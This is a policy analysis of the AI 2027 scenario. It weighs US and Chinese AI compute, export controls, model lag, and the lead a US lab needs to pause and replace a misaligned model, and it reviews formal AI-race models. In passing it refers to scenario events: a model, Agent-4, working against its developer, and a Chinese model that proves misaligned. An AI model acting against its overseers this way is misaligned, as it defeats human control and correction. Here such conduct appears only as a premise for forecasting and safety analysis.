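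The best measure for AI 2027 is the compute inside China, including smuggled chips, because the US could cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and DeepCent could hardly keep its secrets safe on them. The total inside China is 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures and 1.9 million by Epoch's. The story's 10% was therefore a good forecast, at least up to the end of 2025. However, the two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk takes its data on legal purchases and Huawei's chips from Epoch, and both smuggling estimates build on the same earlier study.

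China's share is probably falling. If smugglers bring in as much in 2026 as Epoch estimates they did in 2025, China will have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, plus a little from its smaller chipmakers. Nvidia's production alone will take the world total from 20 million to over 43 million. China would then have 7% or 8% of the total, and less after counting Google's and Amazon's new chips. To reach the 8.3 million it has in the story in August 2027, China would have to multiply its compute by 2.5 in eight months.

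### No merger so far

China shows no sign of merging its AI developers, as it starts to do in mid-2026 in AI 2027. If anything, Chinese AI is becoming less concentrated. In late November, Gul (2026) counted three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state-run newspaper China Daily (2026), also describes progress spreading from DeepSeek to a wider group of developers.

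The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute. ByteDance may well have more, since its cluster in Malaysia is one of the largest items in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. But even a developer with a quarter of all the compute in China would have just over 2% of the world's, while OpenAI used about 11% at the end of 2025.

The leading American developer probably already has about five times as much compute as its largest Chinese competitor, even without pooling. In AI 2027, the Chinese merger cuts that advantage to two to one, and pooling restores it. If China never merged its developers, OpenBrain would need its American rivals' chips much less. But American pooling could prompt a Chinese merger. OpenBrain would still have more compute, with 50% of the world's total against perhaps 7% for the merged Chinese developer.

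A merged Chinese project would also have trouble using its chips together. According to ChinaTalk, about half of the compute in China comes from domestic chips by at least ten designers, and most of the rest comes from Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese datacenters are also small. According to Epoch, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. In AI 2027, DeepCent's main site has 5 million H100-equivalents in August 2027, more than two and a half times what all of China had at the end of 2025.

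### How far behind Chinese models are

The backward-looking lag is how many months ago American models first had the capability that Chinese models have now. This reference defines OpenBrain's lead that way. The forward-looking lag is how many months Chinese models will need to reach today's best American level. It requires a forecast, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag if Chinese companies are progressing more slowly than American companies did over the same range of capability.

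The most useful measure of the backward-looking lag is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply results on it improve as models get better, then gives each model the score that best fits all its results. A model does not need to have taken every test, and success on a hard test counts for more. By this index, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind US models since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

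The US government's testing center, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. The model looked weaker in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes.

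In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this to mean the US lead was gone. But scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index from preliminary results. The score fell between those of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models showed a gap of about six months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four.

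The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking, where the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest American models with strong cyber skills. This weakness is important because, in AI 2027, China has to defend its one big project from American attacks.

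Some reports of near parity measure the gap in performance rather than time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap has closed almost completely, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%. When models improve quickly and the best ones score close together, a few percentage points can still represent several months of work.

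Whether the lag is growing or shrinking is less clear. CAISI thinks Chinese models are falling further behind. Its British counterpart estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying American models could widen the lag to nine months.

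These numbers fit the early part of AI 2027 well, since DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. In the story, the lag falls to two months after China merges its developers and steals Agent-2. A real slowdown that began without either event might start from a longer US lead. But the two leads couldn't be compared by months alone, because AI progress in the story is much faster by late 2027.

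### Models that are not public

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, while OpenBrain's lead in the story comes from Agent-4, an unreleased model. The real American lead is probably also longer if the labs' internal models are counted. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company released it to selected partners on April 7.

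Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview's estimated score, so a forecast is necessary to say how far behind China was. Extending the trend line for all Chinese models, scaling01 expected one to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release and over 12 months after Anthropic's staff first had it. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z AI, reach that score by the end of December 2026, a little under nine months after the release. These forecasts are based on few models, and Moonshot's and Z AI's trends were unusually steep.

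scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back stronger models in the summer of 2026 because the legal status of models with dangerous hacking and weapons knowledge was uncertain. American laboratories test safety more thoroughly, which could hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies also take time to release finished models, so only the difference between the two countries' delays should be added to the measured lag. A real American lead of six to nine months that summer seems reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

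### Chips that China buys, smuggles and makes

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has changed the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the much stronger H200.

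Legal chip sales to China could change the balance faster than anything else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so these exports would nearly double the 3.3 million H100-equivalents estimated above and raise China's share to about 14%. Chinese companies might struggle to pay for so many chips, because the six leading ones earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

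By late 2026, however, the US was tightening its restrictions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the new restrictions threatened further delays for Chinese developers. Moonshot usually needs six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Renting had been the largest gap in the rules, which covered chip sales but not remote access to chips. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

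Smuggling is harder to stop and to measure. Epoch made one estimate from chips that left legal supply chains and another from sales on China's gray market. The first depends mainly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch guesses is about 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Single cases can be very large. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has examined a Singapore company, Megaspeed, that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. The agency that enforces the export controls had a budget of only $200 million in 2025, so more money for enforcement could probably reduce smuggling considerably.

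China cannot yet replace these imports. Huawei's strongest current chip has about half the processing performance of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch expects that through 2030, SMIC will fit only half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC.

The more immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory from China. Half the total will use slower memory, and most of the rest will rely on a stockpile that predates export controls and will probably run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much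 memory as it could get at home, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

### Copying American models

Part of China's measured capability comes from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated methods for distilling American models. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

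Nobody knows how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. scaling01 found that they had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain that, but so could a focus on the skills that popular benchmarks test. Catching up is also easier when someone else has shown which ideas work.

If American companies slow down, the source of China's progress matters more than the size of its lag. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 1, 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer proposed asking what the gap would look like under such a slowdown. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They emphasize distillation because it plausibly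 matters a great deal and American companies could do much to prevent it.

A company that relies on distillation can follow the leader closely but will have trouble passing it. If OpenBrain stopped at its current level and kept its best model private, DeepCent would have nothing better to copy and would have to do the remaining research alone. The four-to-eight-month gap in 2026 may therefore understate how long a Chinese developer would need to overtake a paused American one.

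Stealing a model's weights narrows the gap faster than distilling the model. A distilled model takes time and compute to train and is usually weaker than the original, while a stolen one, such as Agent-2 in AI 2027, is as good as the original from the start. Good security at OpenBrain therefore protects months of its lead, whatever happens to the chip controls.

### The argument over tighter controls

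In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues for much stricter controls. It says that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but far too little compute, and that they stay close only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the US closed these routes, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead would then grow, because more compute also speeds up progress on algorithms. Anthropic also expects that a large lead would reduce the pressure to release models before testing them properly and make China more willing to negotiate about safety.

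Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and chips that cannot go to China are available to American buyers. But its claims about compute are close to Epoch's independent estimates. The lead of 12 to 24 months is much less certain, since it is at least 1.5 times as long as any lag measured in 2026 and assumes that enforcement works.

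Critics of the export controls argue that they speed up Chinese self-reliance, because Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's work. In doing so, the laboratories find faults in Huawei's software and show its engineers what advanced models need, so the next chips are better and attract more users. Epoch considers this plausible but says that the process has barely begun and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. However, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China in 2025, after official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped.

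Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry for years before the controls. China also limited H20 imports after the US had allowed them again, which suggests that the government would pursue self-reliance even without the controls. The controls may still add to that effort, but better software cannot replace the memory and manufacturing machines China lacks, which take years to develop. On present evidence, the controls will increase the American advantage in 2027 and 2028, and any benefit to Huawei will come mostly in the 2030s.

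### Why the date of the takeoff matters

Pooling works best if AI research accelerates soon. The AI Futures Project expects that with weak enforcement America would have a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. Strong enforcement could give it a large lead that lasts until 2035 or longer. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* who writes as one of the scenario's authors gives China a "very serious chance" of overtaking the US after 2030. By then China might be able to make the most advanced lithography machines, and American datacenters could be short of electricity.

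Epoch's newer figures make equality by 2030 look unlikely if China has to depend on its own chips. Even with a very optimistic increase in memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. *Europe 2031*, citing forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, forecasts that China's share of world compute, measured by power, will rise to only about 15% by 2031, while the US will still have a little under 70%.

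Even with a national advantage of that size, the leading American company could have very little advantage of its own. If China put its whole 15% of world compute into DeepCent, OpenBrain had 20%, and research speed grew with the square root of compute (α = 0.5), then with equally good AIs OpenBrain would be only 1.15 times as fast as DeepCent before pooling and 1.8 times as fast with 50% of world compute. If China had 7%, OpenBrain would be 1.7 times as fast before pooling and 2.7 times as fast afterward. A later takeoff would thus make OpenBrain depend more on its competitors' chips and gain less from them.

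In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, so the takeoff falls in the years when the estimated US lead in compute is largest. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, could change those estimates for both countries. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in chip supply.

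## How large a lead the slowdown needs

OpenBrain needs a lead of about two and a quarter months to slow down without losing first place, but its lead is only two months. This estimate of the lead it needs assumes that pooling works as it does in AI 2027 and that sabotage cuts DeepCent's speed by a quarter. Without the pooled compute, OpenBrain would need a lead of three to four and a half months.

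### The break-even condition

These figures come from a condition that is this report's own simplification and does not appear in AI 2027. It uses three quantities. The lead, L, is how many months ago OpenBrain had the capability that DeepCent has now. The time lost, T, is how many months OpenBrain needs to regain, with safer models, the capability it gave up. The rival's pace, s, is DeepCent's speed over a stretch of progress divided by OpenBrain's earlier speed over the same stretch.

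Suppose OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 when DeepCent is L months behind. OpenBrain covered that stretch of progress in L months. DeepCent covers it at s times OpenBrain's old speed, so it reaches Agent-4's level after L/s months. OpenBrain returns to that level after T months, and it gets there first only if

T < L/s

Put another way, OpenBrain's lead has to be longer than s × T.

In the story, T is about three months, from Agent-4 in October to Safer-2 in January. The story dates most events only by month, so T could be off by a few weeks. With L at two months, OpenBrain stays ahead only if s is below two thirds.

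The story does not give s directly. The steady two-month gap from August to October suggests that s was about 1, and the 25% slowdown from sabotage would then reduce it to 0.75. But if research speed is proportional to compute, s could be 0.5, since DeepCent has half as many chips as OpenBrain had before pooling.

| DeepCent's pace | s | L/s | When DeepCent reaches Agent-4's October level | DeepCent's multiplier in mid-December |
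|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to OpenBrain's old pace | 1 | 2 months | Early December | Over 70x |
| Equal, minus 25% for sabotage | 0.75 | 2.7 months | Late December | About 67x |
| Half | 0.5 | 4 months | Early February | About 54x |
| Half, minus 25% for sabotage | 0.375 | 5.3 months | Mid-March | About 48x |

The last column assumes that DeepCent repeats OpenBrain's own progress, from 25x in August to 50x in September and 70x in October.

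### Which pace fits the story

The two companies have AIs of similar capability in December. OpenBrain goes from 20x in late October to about 70x in January, so at a steady rate of growth it would reach roughly 50x in mid-December. If DeepCent kept to OpenBrain's old pace, it would already have passed Agent-4 by then, which does not fit well with similar capability. Half that pace fits December much better, with or without sabotage.

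However, half pace (s = 0.5) is too slow to match February, when DeepCent-1 has a multiplier of 150. DeepCent would only reach 70x at the start of that month, and not until mid-March with sabotage as well. To reach 150x in February, it would have to speed up enormously just as American attacks were getting worse.

The best overall fit is therefore s = 0.75. At that value, DeepCent's multiplier would be 67x in mid-December and OpenBrain's would be 50x. OpenBrain could close that gap in about two weeks, so "similar" is a fair description. DeepCent would reach Agent-4's October level in late December and have until February to roughly double its multiplier.

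The true figure may be a little higher. In Dean's security forecast, American attacks are already slowing DeepCent by 10% in August, and the steady two-month gap includes their effect. Raising the slowdown from 10% to 25% would reduce s only to about 0.83, so DeepCent would need 2.4 months instead of 2.7.

OpenBrain narrowly fails the test with either value. At s = 0.75, DeepCent reaches Agent-4's level about ten days before OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project similarly says that OpenBrain "burned their lead" by slowing down for a few months.

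If OpenBrain loses the lead, it can overtake DeepCent again as long as it is the faster of the two. If it reaches the old level D months after DeepCent and then progresses r times as fast as DeepCent did from that level, it catches up after a further D/(r − 1) months. With the pooled compute and α = 0.5, OpenBrain is 2.2 times as fast as DeepCent once their AIs are equally good, or 3 times as fast if sabotage continues at 25%. At the higher speed, it would make up the ten days in less than a week. That agrees with the story, in which OpenBrain is ahead again by February.

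The condition compares when each company has a model as strong as Agent-4, and mostly leaves out the weeks before that. If only the models in use count, OpenBrain is probably behind as soon as it shuts Agent-4 down, because Safer-1 starts at 20x, while DeepCent should have reached about 25x by early October. OpenBrain still has Agent-4's weights and could restart it in an emergency, but it would be relying on a model it knows is working against it.

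### The recovery without pooling

If OpenBrain had only its original compute throughout, the work of the last two months would take longer. The recovery would then take 4.2 months instead of 3 if α = 0.5, or 6 months if α = 1.

| | T | Lead needed at s = 0.75 | When OpenBrain has the better model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pooling | 3 months | 2.3 months | Early January |
| Without pooling, α = 0.5 | 4.2 months | 3.1 months | End of March |
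| Without pooling, α = 1 | 6 months | 4.5 months | Early June |

The last column uses the catch-up formula above and assumes that the safer models have no further penalty once they match Agent-4. Pooling mainly helps OpenBrain regain the better model sooner, in January instead of at the end of March or in June, though OpenBrain still loses its lead before then. In the story, OpenBrain builds a superintelligent model in April. Without pooling, DeepCent might well have built one first, using an alignment method that does not work.

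These numbers assume that OpenBrain gets all the new compute in early November. A more realistic transfer would give it only half by late December. Even if OpenBrain had that half from the start, giving it 1.75 times its original compute, the recovery would take 3.4 months with α = 0.5 or 3.9 months with α = 1.

Pooling also helps only with work that chips can speed up. The AI Futures Project says that AIs do most of the intellectual work on Safer-2, which would take hundreds of top human researchers many years to do alone. But OpenBrain doesn't fully trust the AIs, so people have to read the experiment reports and the arguments that a model is safe, and debate what to do next.

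If the recovery mostly waits for these people, α is close to 0, and OpenBrain would need about three months whether it had 20% of the world's compute or 50%. Suppose instead that people limit the pace for half of the last two months and chips, with α = 0.5, for the other half. The recovery would then take 3.6 months without pooling, so the extra compute would save less than three weeks. In that case, the merger might help more by adding staff than by adding chips, since many of the trailing companies' employees join OpenBrain.

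The slowdown is meant to let people check new models carefully, but the more carefully they check each one, the less OpenBrain gains from its competitors' compute.

### Other leads and recovery times

The next table gives L/T, the fastest pace DeepCent can keep without reaching the old level before OpenBrain does. OpenBrain stays ahead if s is below the number shown. For instance, with a four-month lead and a six-month recovery, OpenBrain stays ahead if DeepCent moves at less than 67% of OpenBrain's old speed.

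| OpenBrain's lead | T = 3 months | T = 6 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1 month | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2 months (the story) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 months | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4–8 months (measured lag in 2026) | 1.3–2.7 | 0.67–1.3 | 0.33–0.67 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 4 | 2 | 1 |

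At s = 0.75, a two-month lead is too short even for a three-month recovery, while a twelve-month lead is enough for a year-long one. A lead of a month or less is too short unless DeepCent nearly stops. The longer recoveries are quite possible. The story's recovery would take six months without pooling if α = 1, and a year would be a modest delay for a research problem that nobody has solved.

A 10% change in L matters about as much as a 10% change in T or s, because the condition depends only on their ratio. But some of them could plausibly be further from the story's value than others. T could be two to four times as long as in the story. DeepCent's pace, s, might be as low as 0.375, or perhaps as high as 1.5 if it was copying OpenBrain's methods and so catching up. The lead, L, matters most because it has the widest range, from a few weeks to a year.

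The Chinese merger and the theft of Agent-2 cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two by October. With the original six months and s = 1, OpenBrain could have taken nearly six months to recover without falling behind. Without any of its competitors' compute, it would have stayed ahead if α = 0.5 and been about tied with DeepCent if α = 1.

Pooling affects the outcome less than the size of the lead does. At s = 0.75 and α = 0.5, pooling decides who reaches the old level first only if the lead is between 2.3 and 3.1 months. With α = 1, the upper limit is 4.5 months. If the lead is shorter than this range, OpenBrain fails even with the pooled compute, and if it is longer, OpenBrain succeeds without pooling. Preventing the theft of Agent-2 could therefore have helped OpenBrain more than having half of the world's AI chips.

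The measured lag of four to eight months is longer than the three-month recovery, but OpenBrain's lead might shrink as research became dozens of times as fast. The lead would last if DeepCent always did the same things six months later, but it would shrink to weeks if DeepCent needed a fixed amount of research to catch up and could do it with its own automated researchers.

### A faster or slower takeoff

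In AI 2027, AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The AI Futures Project thinks this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

If the lead, the recovery and everything else changed in proportion, the condition would give the same result. But arranging a merger would take about as long as before. The table assumes it still takes a month, with α = 0.5 and s = 0.75.

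| Takeoff | T with pooling | T without pooling | Lead needed with pooling | Lead needed without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | 0.8 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| As in the story | 3 months | 4.2 months | 2.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Five times slower | 13.5 months | 20.8 months | 10 months | 16 months |

In a much faster takeoff, OpenBrain would finish its recovery before the President finished negotiating, so pooling would be useless unless the government had arranged it beforehand. Human checking would also be a much worse bottleneck, since people cannot read five times as fast. In a much slower takeoff, pooling would save over seven months, and there would be time to secure the datacenters and let courts settle any lawsuits.

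Whether a slow takeoff helps OpenBrain overall depends on the size of its lead. If the lead became ten months instead of two, OpenBrain would be in about the same position as in AI 2027, with slightly less lead than it needs. If the lead stayed at two months, a slowdown of more than a year would clearly put DeepCent ahead.

### Formal models of AI races

The condition treats DeepCent's pace as fixed. Economists and other researchers have built models in which each side chooses how much safety to give up, knowing its rivals are making the same choice.

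*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

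When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety, p, equals Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team. The second team could win by reducing its own safety to just below p − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be just below p − Δ too. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is p(1 − e). Reducing safety to win is therefore worthwhile only if p − Δ is larger than p(1 − e), or equivalently if p is larger than Δ/e. The leader can be as safe as Δ/e without provoking a challenge.

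With maximum enmity, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety, which matches the break-even condition when s = 1. With less enmity, the leader can spend more, because its rival would rather let it win than run a large risk of disaster. OpenBrain cannot count on that in AI 2027, because DeepCent's government fears an American victory so much that it orders a quick alignment method and carries on.

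Having fewer teams usually makes the race safer. If teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 88% with seven teams and 67% with two. The risk falls because the average gap between first and second place is larger with fewer teams. In AI 2027, DeepCent is already second and the other American companies are further behind, so closing five American projects would not widen that gap, but giving their compute to OpenBrain would.

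Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities range from 0 to 2. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. OpenBrain is in this position in both October and April, when people argue against more caution because DeepCent is close.

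Secrecy has the opposite effect when the two sides are trying to slow down together. In *pacing*, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei advocated in September 2026, companies slow down so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a game in which two firms continually choose a speed between stopping and racing, while the level of capability people can safely handle rises at a steady rate. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews this line of work and adds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. OpenBrain and DeepCent are highly secretive, so by this reasoning they would struggle to slow down together even if both wanted to.

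The model closest to pooling, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), is about the price of compute. It assumes that each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Both improve as a power of the compute spent on them, much as research speed does with the exponent α. Better performance also makes safety harder to achieve, with each 1% gain in performance reducing safety by about θ%. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of using an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. The capability penalty for Safer-1 is such a tax.

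In the model that Jensen and colleagues analyze, a developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they computed the equilibrium numerically for many combinations of parameters. They describe their results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

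They found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Once its competitors have almost no chance of winning, the favored developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. This is the best theoretical case for pooling. But unless θ is low, small subsidies make the race more dangerous and only large ones make it safer. They conclude by warning against judging moderate interventions by the effects of extreme ones.

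Pooling looks like a moderate intervention by this standard. If performance grows with the square root of compute and both companies spend the same fraction of their chips on performance, OpenBrain's chance of winning rises from 59% with twice DeepCent's compute to 69% with five times as much. DeepCent still has nearly one chance in three, which is a strong reason to keep racing. If performance is proportional to compute, OpenBrain's chance rises from 67% to 83%, and DeepCent has less reason to race.

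The effect of a subsidy also depends on whose AI can cause a disaster. If only the winner's can, it is safer to subsidize a developer that thinks safety is very difficult than a rival that thinks it is easy. OpenBrain after the vote fits the first description fairly well. If any developer's AI can cause a disaster, that result no longer holds, because a subsidy can make a competitor cut corners to keep up, and the favored developer's extra care may not make up for the added risk. AI 2027 is closer to this second case, since both companies build dangerous models and DeepCent's turns out to be misaligned.

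In work that Jensen and colleagues cite, Stafford and Trager found that a leader may gain by sharing some technology with a laggard that leaves the race in return, provided the two are not too close in capability. The deal with the American companies fits this result, because OpenBrain's American competitors are far enough behind to accept it. DeepCent is two months behind and later draws level, so it is probably too close.

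These models are too simple to predict what would happen in AI 2027. Most of them, including the one with subsidies, have each side choose only once, so nobody can lose a lead and regain it. *To regulate or not* (2019) does include time, as a race with a fixed number of steps in which developers that ignore safety move faster. If we add a head start to this race, a safe developer facing a rival that is always 3.5 times as fast would need to begin with over 70% of the steps done to win. A small lead is enough for OpenBrain because its speed penalty shrinks as Safer-1 improves and is gone in about three months.

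A real competitor's reaction is also uncertain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and gave a larger immediate reward, but it built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the expected difference between these groups, or an effect of participants' general attitude to risk. Participants' early choices, their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind mattered more. People playing a game are a poor substitute for a government in a crisis, but the result suggests that DeepCent might not slow down even if OpenBrain convinced it that its own AI was dangerous, and that pooling might lead it to take more risks.

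### A Taiwan war and chip sales to China

StanislavKrym, a commentator on the LessWrong forum, has tested how the slowdown ending would change if China invaded Taiwan. In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, Krym assumes a war would cut the supply of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, and the government would respond by immediately pooling their existing compute. OpenBrain would get 2.5 times as much compute but few new chips after that, while DeepCent's compute would keep growing fivefold a year.

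Krym's simulation adds up each company's progress month by month, and DeepCent catches up completely when it steals Agent-2 in January 2027. With α = 0.5, OpenBrain would have a three-month lead if the invasion happened in March 2026 and an eight-month lead if it happened in November 2026. Krym considers the slowdown ending impossible or highly unlikely with the three-month lead and risky with the eight-month lead. If China did not steal Agent-2, America would keep its lead despite the war.

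With α = 1, the simulation compares the total computation each company has done. If the invasion happened in November 2026, DeepCent's total would catch up with OpenBrain's in February 2028 without pooled US compute and in October 2028 with it, a delay of eight months. If the invasion happened in March 2026, DeepCent would catch up in June 2028 even with pooling, which Krym thinks rules out AI 2027's slowdown ending.

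Both dates have passed without a war, and the simulation's assumptions favor China. It assumes that Chinese companies used only domestic chips, so they lose no compute in the war. When Krym instead assumed that 80% of China's compute came from abroad, the lead after a March 2026 invasion doubled to six months with α = 0.5. China's compute also grew by roughly 1.7 times in 2026, far less than fivefold.

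Krym's scenario points to a weakness in the plan, which is that the US can pool its companies' compute only once. If a war or another emergency had already forced a merger, OpenBrain would have no reserve of chips when it discovered that Agent-4 was misaligned. Recovery would also be slower if the pooled chips were older and harder to replace.

Selling chips to China would have a similar effect without a war. Krym notes that sales would make DeepCent a more dangerous competitor, but might also make the US government more likely to merge its own companies. Doubling DeepCent's compute would multiply its pace by 1.4 if α = 0.5 and by 2 if α = 1. Under the break-even condition, the lead OpenBrain needs would rise by the same factor. Pooling reduces that lead by almost the same factors. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the export of three million H200 chips, which would nearly double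 China's compute. If China gave them all to a merged DeepCent, they would cancel most of OpenBrain's gain from taking over its American competitors' datacenters.

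## How long the slower path can be held

A two-month stop would use up OpenBrain's entire lead, leaving none for a later stop. But as long as OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, it can do research faster, so it can hold back month after month without falling behind. The compute ratio in AI 2027 would have allowed much more caution than OpenBrain shows in the spring of 2028.

### The sustainable pace

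If both companies have equally good models, OpenBrain's full speed is R^α times DeepCent's, where R is the compute ratio and α is the compute exponent. OpenBrain therefore needs 1/R^α of its full speed to keep level. With a ratio of 5, that is about 45% if α = 0.5 and 20% if α = 1. If American sabotage slows DeepCent by 40%, as it does in February 2028, these figures fall to about 27% and 12%.

| Compute ratio | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, with 40% sabotage | α = 1 | α = 1, with 40% sabotage |
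|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (before pooling) | 71% | 42% | 50% | 30% |
| 3.5 (half of the new compute in use) | 53% | 32% | 29% | 17% |
| 5 (all of it in use) | 45% | 27% | 20% | 12% |

At 45%, OpenBrain could do research for 13 days of a 30-day month and spend the other 17 checking the results. Or it could work all month on fewer chips. With an equally good model, it needs only as much compute as DeepCent to match it, whatever α is, so four fifths of OpenBrain's chips would be free for alignment research. The extra days are probably worth more than the extra chips, because OpenBrain has few people who can judge whether a model is safe.

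The time gained can't exceed the time DeepCent would take on its own. The takeoff in AI 2027 lasts about a year. If OpenBrain had held a ratio of 5 throughout and only kept level with DeepCent, that year would have become 2.2 years with α = 0.5, or a little over eight years with α = 1 and constant 40% sabotage.

These figures assume equally good models, so they do not show that OpenBrain could keep using a badly handicapped model forever. With α = 0.5, a compute ratio of 5 offsets a capability penalty of at most 2.2, or 3.7 if sabotage slows DeepCent's progress by 40%. OpenBrain could therefore have sustained Safer-1's initial 3.5-fold penalty only if the attacks on DeepCent had continued or α had been higher.

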